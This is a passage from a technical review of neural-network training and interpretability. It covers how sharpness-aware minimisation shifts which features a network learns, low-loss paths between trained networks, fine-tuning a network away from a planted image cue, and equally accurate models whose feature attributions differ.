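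The smallest version of their data has ten inputs. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label, 1 or −1, and all the others are zero. The function $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5$ classifies every example correctly and gives each of these five inputs a gradient score of 1. The score accurately measures sensitivity, since a signal in any of the five would change the output, but it does not identify which input determined the output in a given example. Gradient times input does, because the other four of these inputs are zero. In BlockMNIST the meaningless pattern is not zero, so multiplying by the input does not reliably remove it.

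The same example suggests why adversarial training helps. Shah and colleagues let the attack change each input by up to 0.35. If the label is 1, lowering all five inputs by that much takes the sum from 1 to −0.75, so the simple sum fails. A network that ignores small values survives:

$$f=\sum_{j=1}^5\big[\max(0,2x_j-1)-\max(0,-2x_j-1)\big].$$

Under the same attack, the output of the network with thresholds falls from 1 to 0.3 but stays on the correct side. On an unaltered example, its gradient score is 2 for the input that carries the signal and 0 for the rest. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained adversarially on these data also highlighted only that input. The total squared gradient is 5 for the simple sum and 4 for the network with thresholds, so a limit on the total would barely distinguish a function that leaks from one that does not.

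## Training for flatness and the features a network learns

Training for flatness could affect which inputs a network responds to, either through the minimum that training reaches or through the steps it takes to get there. The limit on the size of a flat network's input gradient does not determine which inputs these are. The best-known method of training for flatness is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020.

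### The SAM update

Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights $w$. SAM tries to lower the worst loss within a distance $\rho$ of them:

$$\min_w\;\max_{\|\varepsilon\|\le\rho}L(w+\varepsilon).$$

Finding the exact worst point would be too expensive, so SAM treats the loss as a straight slope, on which the worst point lies directly uphill. Each update then has two steps:

$$\tilde w=w+\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|},\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(\tilde w).$$

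The first step climbs to a temporary point $\tilde w$. The second computes the gradient at $\tilde w$ but applies it to the original weights with learning rate $\eta$.

Suppose the two-weight network, with loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$, starts at $(2,0.6)$. The product of the weights is 1.2, so the gradient is $0.2\times(0.6,2)=(0.12,0.4)$. With $\rho=0.1$, SAM climbs to about $(2.029,0.696)$, where the gradient is $(0.286,0.835)$. Applying this gradient to the original weights with $\eta=0.1$ gives $(1.971,0.517)$, whereas gradient descent would give $(1.988,0.560)$. SAM's step is longer because the gradient is larger at the higher point. It also moves slightly along the valley towards the flattest minimum, $(1,1)$. The difference $w_1^2-w_2^2$, which is zero at that minimum, falls from 3.640 to 3.619 under SAM and to 3.639 under gradient descent.

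Andriushchenko and Flammarion report in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that SAM takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, because each update needs two gradients. They found that SAM works best when it computes the uphill step separately for small groups of examples. If only the flatness of the whole training loss mattered, computing that step from all the data would be the more natural choice. The finding therefore suggests that either the details of the update matter or the useful kind of flatness is flatness of the loss on small groups of examples.

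### How a weak feature gains ground

Many data sets contain several features that each predict the label, such as the wheels and the front of a truck. SGD tends to learn the simplest sufficient feature well and the others poorly, which is known as simplicity bias. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, argue that SAM counteracts this bias, and that the cause is SAM's update rather than the flatness of the solution.

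Each example in their toy data has four inputs. The first two place it on a straight line and the other two place it on a spiral, and either pair is enough to separate the two classes. The network turns each pair into one number, $\varphi_{\text{easy}}$ for the line and $\varphi_{\text{hard}}$ for the spiral, and outputs $v_{\text{easy}}\varphi_{\text{easy}}+v_{\text{hard}}\varphi_{\text{hard}}$. To keep the analysis simple, the uphill step changes only the weights $v_{\text{easy}}$ and $v_{\text{hard}}$, while the downhill step updates the whole network.

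For an example with label $y=\pm1$, the step that training takes in the earlier layers is proportional to

$$y\,\underbrace{\sigma\big(-y(v_{\text{easy}}\varphi_{\text{easy}}+v_{\text{hard}}\varphi_{\text{hard}})\big)}_{\text{weight of the example}}\;\big(v_{\text{easy}}\nabla\varphi_{\text{easy}}+v_{\text{hard}}\nabla\varphi_{\text{hard}}\big),$$

where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Once the easy feature gives a confident correct answer, the first factor is close to zero and the example teaches the network almost nothing more about either feature.

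SAM's uphill step looks for the change in $v$ that hurts most, which mainly means reducing the weight on whichever feature is doing most of the work. Suppose $y=1$, both weights are 1, $\varphi_{\text{easy}}=3$ and $\varphi_{\text{hard}}=0.5$. With $\rho=0.5$, the temporary weights are 0.51 on the easy feature and 0.92 on the hard one. This has two effects:

- **The example counts for more.** Its weight rises from 0.029 to 0.121, because the temporary network is less sure of the answer. At the same temporary weights, an example with an easy value of only 1 rises from 0.182 to 0.276, so the two examples contribute more equally than before.
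- **The hard feature gets a larger share.** Multiplying the example's weight by each $v$ gives the strength of the learning signal. It becomes 3.8 times as strong for the hard feature but only 2.1 times as strong for the easy one.

In the experiments, both methods classified the toy data perfectly, but SGD learned a poor version of the spiral feature. The error of $\varphi_{\text{hard}}$ alone fell as $\rho$ increased from zero. The ratio of the actual weights $v$ hardly changed with $\rho$, so the rebalancing came from the temporary weights.

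To test whether the two effects cause the improvement, Springer and colleagues trained with ordinary SGD but imposed a fixed ratio of hard to easy weight on one or both of the factors in the formula. Changing either factor alone improved the hard feature by a similar amount, and changing both matched SAM. The gain therefore does not require an uphill step. The modified training might also end in a flatter minimum, so the test does not completely exclude flatness, but the two effects are enough to explain the gain without it.

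### Feature quality on images

For real images, the researchers measured feature quality with a linear probe. They froze the trained network and fitted a new linear classifier to predict the feature from the network's last-layer values. The probe's training and test data contained every combination of the two features equally often, so the probe could not predict one feature from the other. They defined the easy feature as the one with the lower probing error after SGD training.

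CelebA contains photographs of faces, and Waterbirds shows birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Each image in the other two data sets joins a digit from MNIST to a photograph from CIFAR-10 or a clothing image from FashionMNIST. The table gives the probing error in per cent, averaged over four runs.

| Data set | Easy feature | SGD | SAM | Hard feature | SGD | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
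| CelebA | Hair colour | 10.9 | 8.7 | Gender | 20.9 | 15.1 |
| Waterbirds | Bird type | 11.7 | 7.8 | Background | 21.8 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | Digit | 0.1 | 0.1 | Photograph | 12.7 | 10.2 |
| FashionMNIST-MNIST | Digit | 5.8 | 0.3 | Clothing | 11.6 | 10.5 |

The improvement in the hard feature is clearest on CelebA. On Waterbirds it is 2.1 points, about the same as SAM's standard deviation between runs, and on the clothing images it is smaller than SGD's standard deviation. The researchers also tried more settings for SAM than for SGD, because they tuned $\rho$ as well as the learning rate.

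Springer and colleagues also used three collections from DomainBed, a benchmark that shows the same kinds of object in different styles, such as photographs and sketches. They trained on all styles but one, then fitted and tested a linear probe on the remaining style. SAM had the higher accuracy in all 12 cases, by 0.3 to 2.9 percentage points. Average accuracy rose from 75.8 to 77.4 per cent on OfficeHome, from 91.4 to 92.7 on PACS and from 82.2 to 83.8 on VLCS. Because the probe learned from labelled images in the remaining style, these figures measure how useful the features are after retraining the last layer, not how well the original classifier transfers.

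A probe measures what a network encodes, which can differ from what its classifier uses. The CelebA networks were trained to predict hair colour, and SAM made gender easier to read from their internal values. This helps someone who later needs to predict gender, but it does not show whether the hair-colour classifier relied on gender more or less, so it cannot be used to predict how attribution scores would change.

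### More features in fewer dimensions

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (2023) seems to suggest the opposite. It reports that SAM reduces the rank of a network's internal features, measured as the number of independent directions needed to capture 99 per cent of the variation in a layer's values. The reduction occurred in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers, and in classification, regression and image-text training.

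The paper explains the effect in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. To first order, SAM adds $\rho\|\nabla L\|$ to the loss. Consider a single example $x$ with halved squared error, and let $r$ be the prediction error and $h_j$ the value of an active neuron $j$. The added term contributes a pull that lowers the neuron's input by

$$\eta\rho\,\frac{|r|\,h_j\,\|x\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|}$$

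in each update. The pull is stronger on more active neurons and can help to switch some of them off on many inputs, leaving fewer dimensions in use. It also shrinks with the error $r$, so it acts mainly before the network fits the example. Low rank did not account for SAM's better accuracy, however, because forcing a network's features to have low rank did not by itself improve generalisation.

A network can learn more features while using fewer dimensions. Suppose it stores the digit in a CIFAR-MNIST image as 1 or −1 in one hidden value and the photograph's class as 1 or −1 in another. The two values always agree in training, so each image gives either $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$. These points lie on a line through the origin, so the rank is one even though the network has learned both features. The rank rises to two only on data where the values agree for some images and differ for others.

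The 99 per cent threshold can also hide a feature. If the first value were 10 or −10 and the second 0.5 or −0.5, the second would account for at most 0.25 per cent of the variance on balanced data. The rank would be one, but a probe could read the second feature perfectly. A network can also have a high rank because its values vary with lighting or pose, even if it encodes the hard feature poorly. SAM could reduce such variation while improving both labelled features, but confirming this would require measuring rank and probing error on the same networks.

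Low rank may be more closely related to flatness itself than balanced learning is. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* studies whether flat solutions have simpler features when training reaches them by a different method, SGD with random errors added to the labels. A small example shows why they might. Suppose two neurons with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ produce $f=w_1^3+w_2^3$ for a single input of 1 with target 2. At an exact fit with halved squared error, the trace of the Hessian is $9(w_1^4+w_2^4)$. It is 18 when both weights are 1, and 22.7 when one neuron produces the whole output. The flattest solution therefore has two identical neurons, which span only one dimension.

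Whether training for flatness favors duplicate neurons depends on the activation function. For two ReLU neurons with outgoing weights, it does not, because the lowest possible trace is 4 whether one neuron produces the whole output or the two share it equally.

### Depth and the order of learning

The balancing effect needs more than one layer. In the linear model with a duplicated input, SAM leaves the difference between the weights on $a$ and $c$ unchanged, just as gradient descent does, so it cannot split the credit between them more equally.

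*Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) studa how depth changes this in a linear diagonal network, $f(x)=\sum_j\beta_jx_j$, where each coefficient $\beta_j$ is a product of $L$ weights, one from each layer. The network is trained as a two-class classifier with the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-yf})$. At depth one, SAM and gradient descent end with coefficients in the same direction for almost every linearly separable data set.

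At depth two, their main analysis uses a single example with inputs $0<\mu_1<\dots<\mu_d$ and label 1. A "strong" feature here is simply a large input. Both layers start from the same positive weights, so $\beta_j=w_j^2$. Apart from a common factor that sets the overall speed, each coefficient grows at the relative rate

$$2\mu_j\left(1-\frac{\rho\mu_j}{n}\right),\qquad n=\sqrt{2\sum_k\mu_k^2w_k^2}.$$

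Gradient descent corresponds to $\rho=0$, where the strongest feature always grows fastest. SAM slows the growth of strong features more than that of weak ones, especially while the weights, and therefore $n$, are small. With inputs of size 1 and 2, $\rho=1$ and starting weights of 0.8, the growth rates are 2 and 4 under gradient descent but 1.21 and 0.84 under SAM, so SAM makes the weak feature grow faster. Once the weights have grown enough for $n$ to pass 3, the strong feature grows faster.

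Moon and colleagues proved that the order depends on the size $\alpha$ of the starting weights. For inputs 1 and 2, all the coefficients eventually shrink and the network fails to learn if $\alpha$ is below a threshold that lies somewhere between 0.32 and 0.60. Between that threshold and 0.95, the fastest-growing coefficient can shift from the weak feature's to the strong one's, a pattern they call sequential feature amplification. Above 0.95, the strong feature's coefficient grows fastest from the beginning. In some of their examples with several inputs, a weaker feature's coefficient must at some point be more than ten times the strongest feature's.

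The preference for weak features is temporary. If the loss goes to zero and the direction of the coefficients settles, SAM at depth two ends in the same direction as gradient descent. For this single example, that direction uses only the strongest input. The early preference comes from SAM's uphill step, whose fixed length matters less as the weights grow. The flatness of a final minimum cannot explain it, because the logistic loss has no minimum at finite weights. Because the preference fades, stopping training early could leave a network that relies on different inputs from one trained for longer.

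A variant that moves every weight by the same amount $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss can make the preference for the weaker input permanent. With inputs 1 and 2, $\rho=1$ and starting weights of 1.5 and 0.5, the stronger input's coefficient shrinks to zero while the weaker input's coefficient grows without limit.

### Attribution maps after SAM

Moon and colleagues also compared the attributions of networks trained with SAM and with gradient descent, which few studies have done directly. One experiment used a two-layer linear convolutional network and an artificial image made of five bands of spatial frequency, from weak to strong. They computed gradient times input and measured how much of it fell in each band. After gradient descent, the same band dominated for every size of starting weights. After SAM, a weak band dominated when the starting weights were small, and the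 dominant band shifted towards the strong ones as the starting weights increased.

They used Grad-CAM for photographs and digits. This method weights a convolutional layer's feature maps by their effect on the class score and combines them into a heat map over the image. They trained two-layer convolutional ReLU networks on 1,000 MNIST images of the digits 0 to 3, with $\rho=0.5$. The maps for gradient descent mostly highlighted the white digit, while the maps for SAM mostly highlighted the black background. Over a range of starting sizes, the average brightness of the pixels that scored above 0.5 was close to zero with SAM and higher with gradient descent.

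In the same comparison on 1,000 photographs of house numbers, with $\rho=0.05$, SAM again favoured dark regions. Its maps highlighted the digits when they were darker than the background, and the background when it was darker. On two classes from CIFAR-10, SAM emphasised dimmer pixels when the starting weights were small, but the two methods were more alike with larger starting weights. The results are example maps and plots, with no numerical summary.

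The MNIST maps fit the theory less well than they seem to. Black pixels have the value 0, and in the diagonal network the weights on an input that is always 0 get no gradient and never grow. The theory therefore predicts more reliance on dim pixels but not on black ones. Gradient times input and integrated gradients from a black baseline always score black pixels zero, so neither method could have shown SAM's apparent shift to the background. Grad-CAM can highlight a black area because it scores hidden values, which also depend on neighbouring pixels and any biases. Moon and colleagues did not check whether blanking out the highlighted regions changed the predictions.

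### Curvature and feature alignment in fine-tuning

In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, to classify ImageNet photographs. Their method, GRACE, has separate terms for flat weights and stable features, which offers another way to compare their effects. It freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. One term perturbs these additions to raise the loss, as SAM does, with more complex perturbations in layers where the curvature is higher. The other keeps the model's internal features for an image similar when the image or the weights change.

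| Version | ImageNet accuracy | Other image collections | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither term | 72.8% | 55.0% | 8.2% |
| Feature alignment only | 72.0% | 56.5% | 8.6% |
| Weight perturbation only | 72.5% | 54.0% | 22.2% |
| Both | 74.2% | 57.0% | 22.4% |

The last column averages accuracy on deliberately altered images and on natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong. Feature alignment alone improved accuracy on other image collections. Weight perturbation alone slightly reduced accuracy on those collections but greatly improved it on adversarial images. However, the formula for the perturbation term also includes ordinary adversarial training, so the gain on adversarial images may come from training on altered inputs rather than from lower curvature.

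Comparisons with other fine-tuning methods are better evidence that flatter weights can occur without more stable features. Chopra and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the average features of a class on ImageNet and on images in other styles. It was 0.84 after ordinary fine-tuning. TeCoA, an adversarial training method, roughly halved the largest Hessian eigenvalue but lowered the similarity to 0.78. WiSE-FT, which keeps the weights close to those of the original model, reduced the eigenvalue by only about 6 per cent but raised the similarity to 0.91.

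## Connected minima that rely on different cues

SAM and similar methods influence which solution a network reaches during training. Mode connectivity is the finding that low-loss paths join solutions that were trained separately. Suppose one network recognises an object by its shape and another by a cue such as the background. If a low-loss path joins them, reliance must shift from one cue to the other somewhere along the path with little effect on the training loss.

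### Finding a low-loss path

Two groups found such paths independently in 2018. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained the path itself. They kept two trained networks $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ fixed and joined them by the curve

$$\phi(t)=(1-t)^2\theta_A+2t(1-t)\theta_M+t^2\theta_B,\qquad 0\le t\le1.$$

The third set of weights, $\theta_M$, controls how the curve bends. Each training step picks a random $t$ and adjusts $\theta_M$ to lower the loss of the network $\phi(t)$, which reduces the average loss along the whole curve. Two straight segments that meet at $\theta_M$ also work.

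The toy network with loss $(vw-1)^2$ shows why a curved path helps. The loss is zero at $(2,\tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12,2)$, but it is 0.32 at $(1.25,1.25)$, halfway along the straight line between them. With $\theta_M=(0.75,0.75)$, the curve passes through $(1,1)$ and the loss along it never exceeds 0.00025.

The contrast was just as large in image classifiers. Halfway along the straight line between two VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, test error reached 90 per cent, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. It reached 80 per cent for a 158-layer ResNet and 66 per cent for a wide ResNet. Along the trained curves, test error stayed nearly constant.

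Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) borrowed a method from chemistry in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between two solutions and moved each one downhill in loss, but only at right angles to the chain, so it could not slide towards either end. They kept the networks evenly spaced and inserted new ones wherever the loss between neighbours was too high. The table shows averages over pairs of solutions.

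| Network and data | Training loss at the ends | Highest training loss on the path | Test error at the ends | Highest test error on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 21.4% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 30.3% | 32.4% |

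The loss varies little along the paths compared with the loss of an untrained network (2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100), but for the ResNet-56 it still rises sevenfold from its value at the ends. The measured path losses are upper limits, since a better search might find a lower path.

The networks along a path do not all compute the same function. In the ResNets and DenseNets that Draxler and colleagues trained, the sets of test images misclassified by two solutions overlapped by at most 70 per cent. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of the network at one end of a curve with those of another network on the curve. Once the second network was 40 per cent of the way along, this average was as accurate as the average of the two separately trained networks at the ends. Averaging could not produce this gain if the networks differed only by a parameter symmetry, because their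 predictions would be identical.

### Matching the neurons before drawing a straight line

Two networks can work the same way even when the loss is high on the straight line between their weights. For example, the network $f=\max(0,x_1)-\max(0,x_2)$ has one neuron with input $x_1$ and outgoing weight 1, and another with input $x_2$ and outgoing weight −1. Swapping the two neurons leaves the function unchanged. But averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks gives both neurons an outgoing weight of zero, so the network halfway between them outputs zero on every input.

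Researchers therefore reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before they measure the loss along the straight line between the two networks' weights. The usual algorithm runs both networks on the same images and, in each layer, pairs the neurons whose values are most alike. It works one layer at a time because finding the best order for the whole network is computationally intractable. A remaining barrier could therefore come from a poor match.

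Rescaling can also create a barrier, but Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023) that it matters less in practice than the order of the neurons, because random starting weights make every order equally likely, while training rarely reaches extreme rescalings. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that, once the neurons are reordered to match, a straight line of low loss connects any two solutions SGD finds.

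### What symmetry explains

*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) explains some of these connections exactly, for linear networks with $l$ square weight matrices and enough independent training inputs to fix the overall function. The exact solutions differ only by invertible linear transformations of the hidden values. Invertible matrices form two separate sets, one with positive determinants and one with negative, because a continuous path between them would have to pass through a matrix with determinant zero, which is not invertible. Each of the $l-1$ hidden layers therefore doubles the number of connected pieces, so the exact solutions form $2^{l-1}$ of them.

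The toy network has $l=2$, which gives the two branches of the hyperbola $vw=1$. In wider networks, swapping two neurons changes the sign of the determinant and so moves a solution from one piece to another. All the solutions are therefore connected if neurons can be reordered. The number of pieces also depends on the architecture. A three-layer network with one neuron per layer has four pieces, and adding a connection that skips the first two layers reduces this to three.

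Zhao and colleagues also prove that the loss can rise sharply along a straight line between two solutions on the same connected piece. In the toy network, the solutions $(10,0.1)$ and $(0.1,10)$ lie on one branch of the hyperbola, but the loss halfway between them is about 600. Moving the solutions further apart can make this barrier arbitrarily high, but it stays bounded if the weights do. A straight line also stays close to the solutions if the curve of solutions joining its ends bends only gently. If that curve has curvature at most $\kappa$, has ends a distance $d$ apart, and does not loop back on itself, the line is at most roughly $\kappa d^2/8$ away from it.

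This theory does not explain how networks with different predictions are connected. All the exact solutions in the linear model compute the same function, so every attribution stays the same along the connecting paths. But the image classifiers at the ends of a low-loss path make different mistakes, so the path must include changes that are not symmetries. Zhao and colleagues note that a full account of nonlinear networks would need the complete set of symmetries, which is unknown for many architectures.

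### Networks trained with and without a planted cue

To find out whether connected networks use the same cues, Lubana and colleagues planted cues that they could control. They made three data sets:

- **CIFAR-10 with a box.** A box of 3 by 3 pixels appears in a place that depends on the class.
- **CIFAR-100 with a coloured box.** The box's colour gives the first digit of the class number and its position gives the second.
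- **Dominoes.** Each CIFAR-10 photograph is joined to a clothing image from FashionMNIST that always goes with that class.

Networks learn such simple cues more readily than the shape of an object. Lubana and colleagues trained some networks on images with the cue and others on images without it, then tested both on four versions of the test images. One version kept the correct cue, another removed it, and a third replaced it with a random cue. The last kept the cue but replaced the photograph with one from a random class, so only a network that follows the cue would give the class the cue indicates.

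They call a network invariant to a change in its input if the change does not raise its loss, and call two networks mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same changes. This definition ignores the size and sign of a network's response to each input. In the linear model with a duplicated input, the weights $(1,1,1)$ and $(5,1,-3)$ count as similar because both models respond to all three inputs, although their gradient scores for $c$ are 1 and −3.

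Both kinds of network did well on images with the correct cue, and a curve of the type Garipov and colleagues used joined them without a loss barrier. A straight line between them crossed a barrier, even after neuron matching. Loss did not stay low along the curve on images with altered cues, because the networks at its two ends responded to those images differently. Lubana and colleagues show that with enough parameters some low-loss path must exist even between networks that use completely different cues, so the existence of a curve does not show which cues they share.

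They then took networks trained with the cue and fine-tuned them on images without it. The next table compares each network before and after fine-tuning.

| Training before fine-tuning | Learning rate in fine-tuning | Low-loss straight line? | Similar response to altered images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue in some of the images | Small or medium | Yes | Yes |
| Cue in some of the images | Large | No | No |
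| Cue in every image | Any | No | No |

With a small or medium learning rate, the network still relied on the cue after 100 training passes through images without it. Networks trained with the cue in every image changed more because they had learned nothing useful about the photographs and had to learn from scratch.

From these results, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight line of low loss joins two solutions, after allowing for symmetries, the two networks must be mechanistically dissimilar. They prove this for a simplified network with one hidden layer. They acknowledge that the converse is false. In a linear model, for example, every point on the straight line between two exact solutions is also an exact solution, even if the two solutions use different inputs. They expect a low-loss line between dissimilar networks mainly when the two cues are about equally complex.

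### Moving a network off an unwanted cue

If a barrier goes with a change of cue, creating a barrier might force such a change. Lubana and colleagues built a fine-tuning method on this idea, connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), which minimises the sum of three terms:

1. The ordinary classification loss on a small set of clean images, which do not contain the cue.
2. A barrier term, which pushes the loss on images with the cue towards 1 at random points on the straight line between the new weights and the original ones.
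3. An invariance term, which takes the average values in the network's second-to-last layer for each class and brings them closer together on images with and without the cue.

They trained ResNet-18 networks on 47,500 images and fine-tuned them on 2,500 clean ones. The results below are for CIFAR-10 when 70 per cent of the original training images contained the box. A network that ignored the box would score the same in the first three columns and about 10 per cent in the last.

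| Fine-tuning method | No cue | Correct cue | Random cue | Random photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.8% | 98.6% | 27.7% | 78.6% |
| Last layer only | 70.9% | 95.8% | 29.9% | 65.8% |
| Last layer, then all layers | 69.6% | 87.3% | 18.7% | 72.5% |
| CBFT | 73.2% | 69.2% | 72.3% | 8.6% |
| CBFT without the barrier term | 75.9% | 90.0% | 72.1% | 18.6% |
| CBFT without the invariance term | 72.9% | 65.2% | 71.3% | 8.3% |

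Ordinary fine-tuning gives slightly higher accuracy than CBFT on clean images, but the accuracy of the ordinarily fine-tuned network falls sharply when the box is misplaced. CBFT almost removes the network's reliance on the box. A new network trained on the 2,500 clean images alone reached only 47.5 per cent accuracy, so CBFT also preserved much of what the original network had learned about the photographs.

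On CIFAR-10, the invariance term without the barrier term gives 72.1 per cent accuracy with a random box, so this result alone is weak support for the role of connectivity. Support is stronger on CIFAR-100, where removing the barrier term lowered accuracy with a random cue from 34.7 to 13.7 per cent when 70 per cent of training images had the cue. It also raised the share of random photographs that the network classified by their cue from 21.2 to 88.9 per cent. But part of CBFT's advantage over the other methods may come from fine-tuning on images with the cue, since the others use only clean images.

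A barrier does not determine which new solution the network finds. On Dominoes, fine-tuning without the invariance term gave 74.6 per cent accuracy on images without a clothing cue but only 28.2 per cent when the correct clothing image was present. The network had learned to treat the correct cue as evidence against the class. CBFT also has limits when the cue is very common. When 90 per cent of CIFAR-100 training images contained the cue, the network still followed it on 46.0 per cent of random photographs.

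### Text classifiers that fall into groups

Planted cues make the differences between networks large by design. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues looked for differences that arise by chance. They studied 100 BERT classifiers fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The classifiers differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the training data and the starting weights of the last layer.

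They tested these classifiers on the part of HANS where both sentences contain the same words. "The dog scared the cat" does not imply "The dog was scared by the cat", but a classifier that only compares words would predict that it does.

Juneja and colleagues measured connection with the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier between any two points on the straight line joining two networks. A barrier's height is how far the loss rises above a straight interpolation between the losses at its two ends. If the loss along a line starts at 0.5, dips to 0.2, rises to 0.45, dips to 0.2 again and returns to 0.5, there is no barrier between the ends, but the convexity gap is 0.25, the height of the barrier between the two dips. They computed the gaps from ordinary test sentences and sorted the networks into two groups based on the gaps.

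| Task | Measure | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | Accuracy, ordinary sentences | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| | Accuracy, HANS word overlap | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Do two questions mean the same? | F1 score, ordinary questions | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| | F1 score, reordered questions | 0.436 | 0.424 |

In the first task, the 12 networks in the smaller group behaved almost as if word order did not matter. The larger group did better but still got most of these HANS sentences wrong. Its networks tended to rely on a different shortcut, accepting any second sentence that forms a grammatical unit within the first. The smaller group tended to do better on sentences designed to expose that shortcut, so the groups differ in more than overall quality.

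In the second task, the groups differed very little on reordered questions and more clearly on ordinary ones. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that word order may not be the right description of this difference. In a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one of 48 networks stood apart, and it did best on sentences from new sources.

Group membership predicted the HANS results much better than sharpness did. According to the standard neuron-matching algorithm, the neurons were already in matching order, so differences in neuron order probably do not explain the barriers. But ordinary distance in parameter space separated the groups about as well as the convexity gap, so it is unclear whether the barriers or the distances matter more. During training, networks well inside a group moved further into it, while some near the boundary drifted from the smaller group to the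 larger one.

Juneja and colleagues also found curved paths of nearly constant ordinary loss between networks from different groups, but the loss on the HANS sentences peaked partway along these paths. A path that is nearly flat on ordinary sentences can therefore pass through networks that rely more heavily on the shortcut than the better of the two end networks does.

The groups may be specific to BERT's pre-training. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was trained for longer with a slightly different objective, did better on HANS and formed no clear groups. Training BERT's last layer before the rest of the network also made the groups much less distinct. Larger language models may therefore not divide in the same way.

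### Ridge Rider and the coloured digits

The methods described so far connect solutions that training has already found. In *Ridge Rider* (2020), Parker-Holder, Metz and colleagues used curvature to search for different solutions from the start. Their algorithm begins at or near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss curves downwards in some directions. These directions are Hessian eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues, which the paper calls "ridges".

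Gradient descent tends to favour the steepest of these directions. With curvatures of −2 and −1 and a learning rate of 0.1, fifty steps multiply a small displacement by about 9,100 in the first direction but only 117 in the second. Ridge Rider instead sends a separate copy of the network along each chosen eigenvector. It recomputes the eigenvector after every step, because the eigenvector turns as the weights change, and stops when a set condition is met, such as the loss no longer falling. It can then branch again.

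Here "ridge" does not mean a connected set of equally good solutions, as it does elsewhere in this report. The toy network has a saddle at $(0,0)$, with curvature −2 in the direction that increases $v$ and $w$ equally. Following this direction from the saddle and finishing with gradient descent leads to $(1,1)$ one way and $(-1,-1)$ the other. The loss falls from 1 to 0 on each route, and each route meets a branch of the hyperbola at a right angle. The hyperbola is the ridge in this report's sense, because the loss stays at zero along it.

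In a small network trained on ordinary MNIST digits, the eigenvector that the algorithm started with at the saddle affected the order in which the network learned the digits. The most strongly curved directions led it to learn 0 and 1 first, and directions in the middle of the range led it to learn 2 and 3 first. The starting direction was not enough to reach a good solution, since accuracy never passed 90 per cent when the direction stayed fixed but reached about 98 per cent when the algorithm kept updating the eigenvector.

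The coloured-digit experiment tested whether this kind of search could avoid a misleading cue, in this case colour. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, so a model that identified every digit correctly would score 75 per cent. Colour agreed with the label in 80 per cent of one training set and 90 per cent of another, but in only 10 per cent of the test set.

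| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 69.7% | 65.7% |
| Ridge Rider | 65.5% | 58.4% |

Ordinary training produced a classifier that relied on colour and failed when the relation between colour and label reversed. Ridge Rider did much better, though not as well as invariant risk minimisation, a method for finding features whose relation to the label is the same in both training sets.

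The experiment does not cleanly test whether each eigenvector corresponds to a cue. Parker-Holder and colleagues found no consistent direction to follow with the raw inputs, so they first trained part of the network to produce features for which the Hessians of the two training sets shared an eigenvector of negative curvature. Requiring the two sets to agree in this way could account for much of the preference for digits over colour. Colour is also the better predictor in the training data, so the solution that relies on it fits that data better, and the two solutions do not lie on one ridge of equally good solutions.

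### What a low-loss path shows about input features

A low-loss path between two networks that use different cues shows that the training loss does not determine which cue a network uses. The path follows flat directions in the weights, along which one cue can replace the other with little increase in training loss. These directions are not parameter symmetries, because the networks respond differently when a cue in the input changes. If the outputs vary smoothly with the weights and inputs, the gradient scores also change gradually along the path, from those of one network to those of the other.

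A low-loss path between two networks does not show that they rely on any of the same input features. Even a straight path does not show this. When an input is duplicated, a straight low-loss path connects a linear model that uses only the first copy to one that uses only the second. A loss barrier that remains after matching the networks' neurons is better evidence that they differ, but it does not identify the cue involved.

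To find out which cues the networks rely on, one has to alter the cues one at a time and test networks along the path as well as at its ends. This seems worth doing even for networks trained in the same way, given the groups that Juneja and colleagues found. Checking that ordinary loss stayed low along the path would not have revealed the peak in HANS loss between those groups.

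## Equally accurate networks with different attributions

Two networks can rely on different cues and still fit the data equally well, whether or not a low-loss path joins them. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many such models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A feature attribution computed from a single network may therefore reflect chance in how that network was trained.

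### The Rashomon set and the ridge

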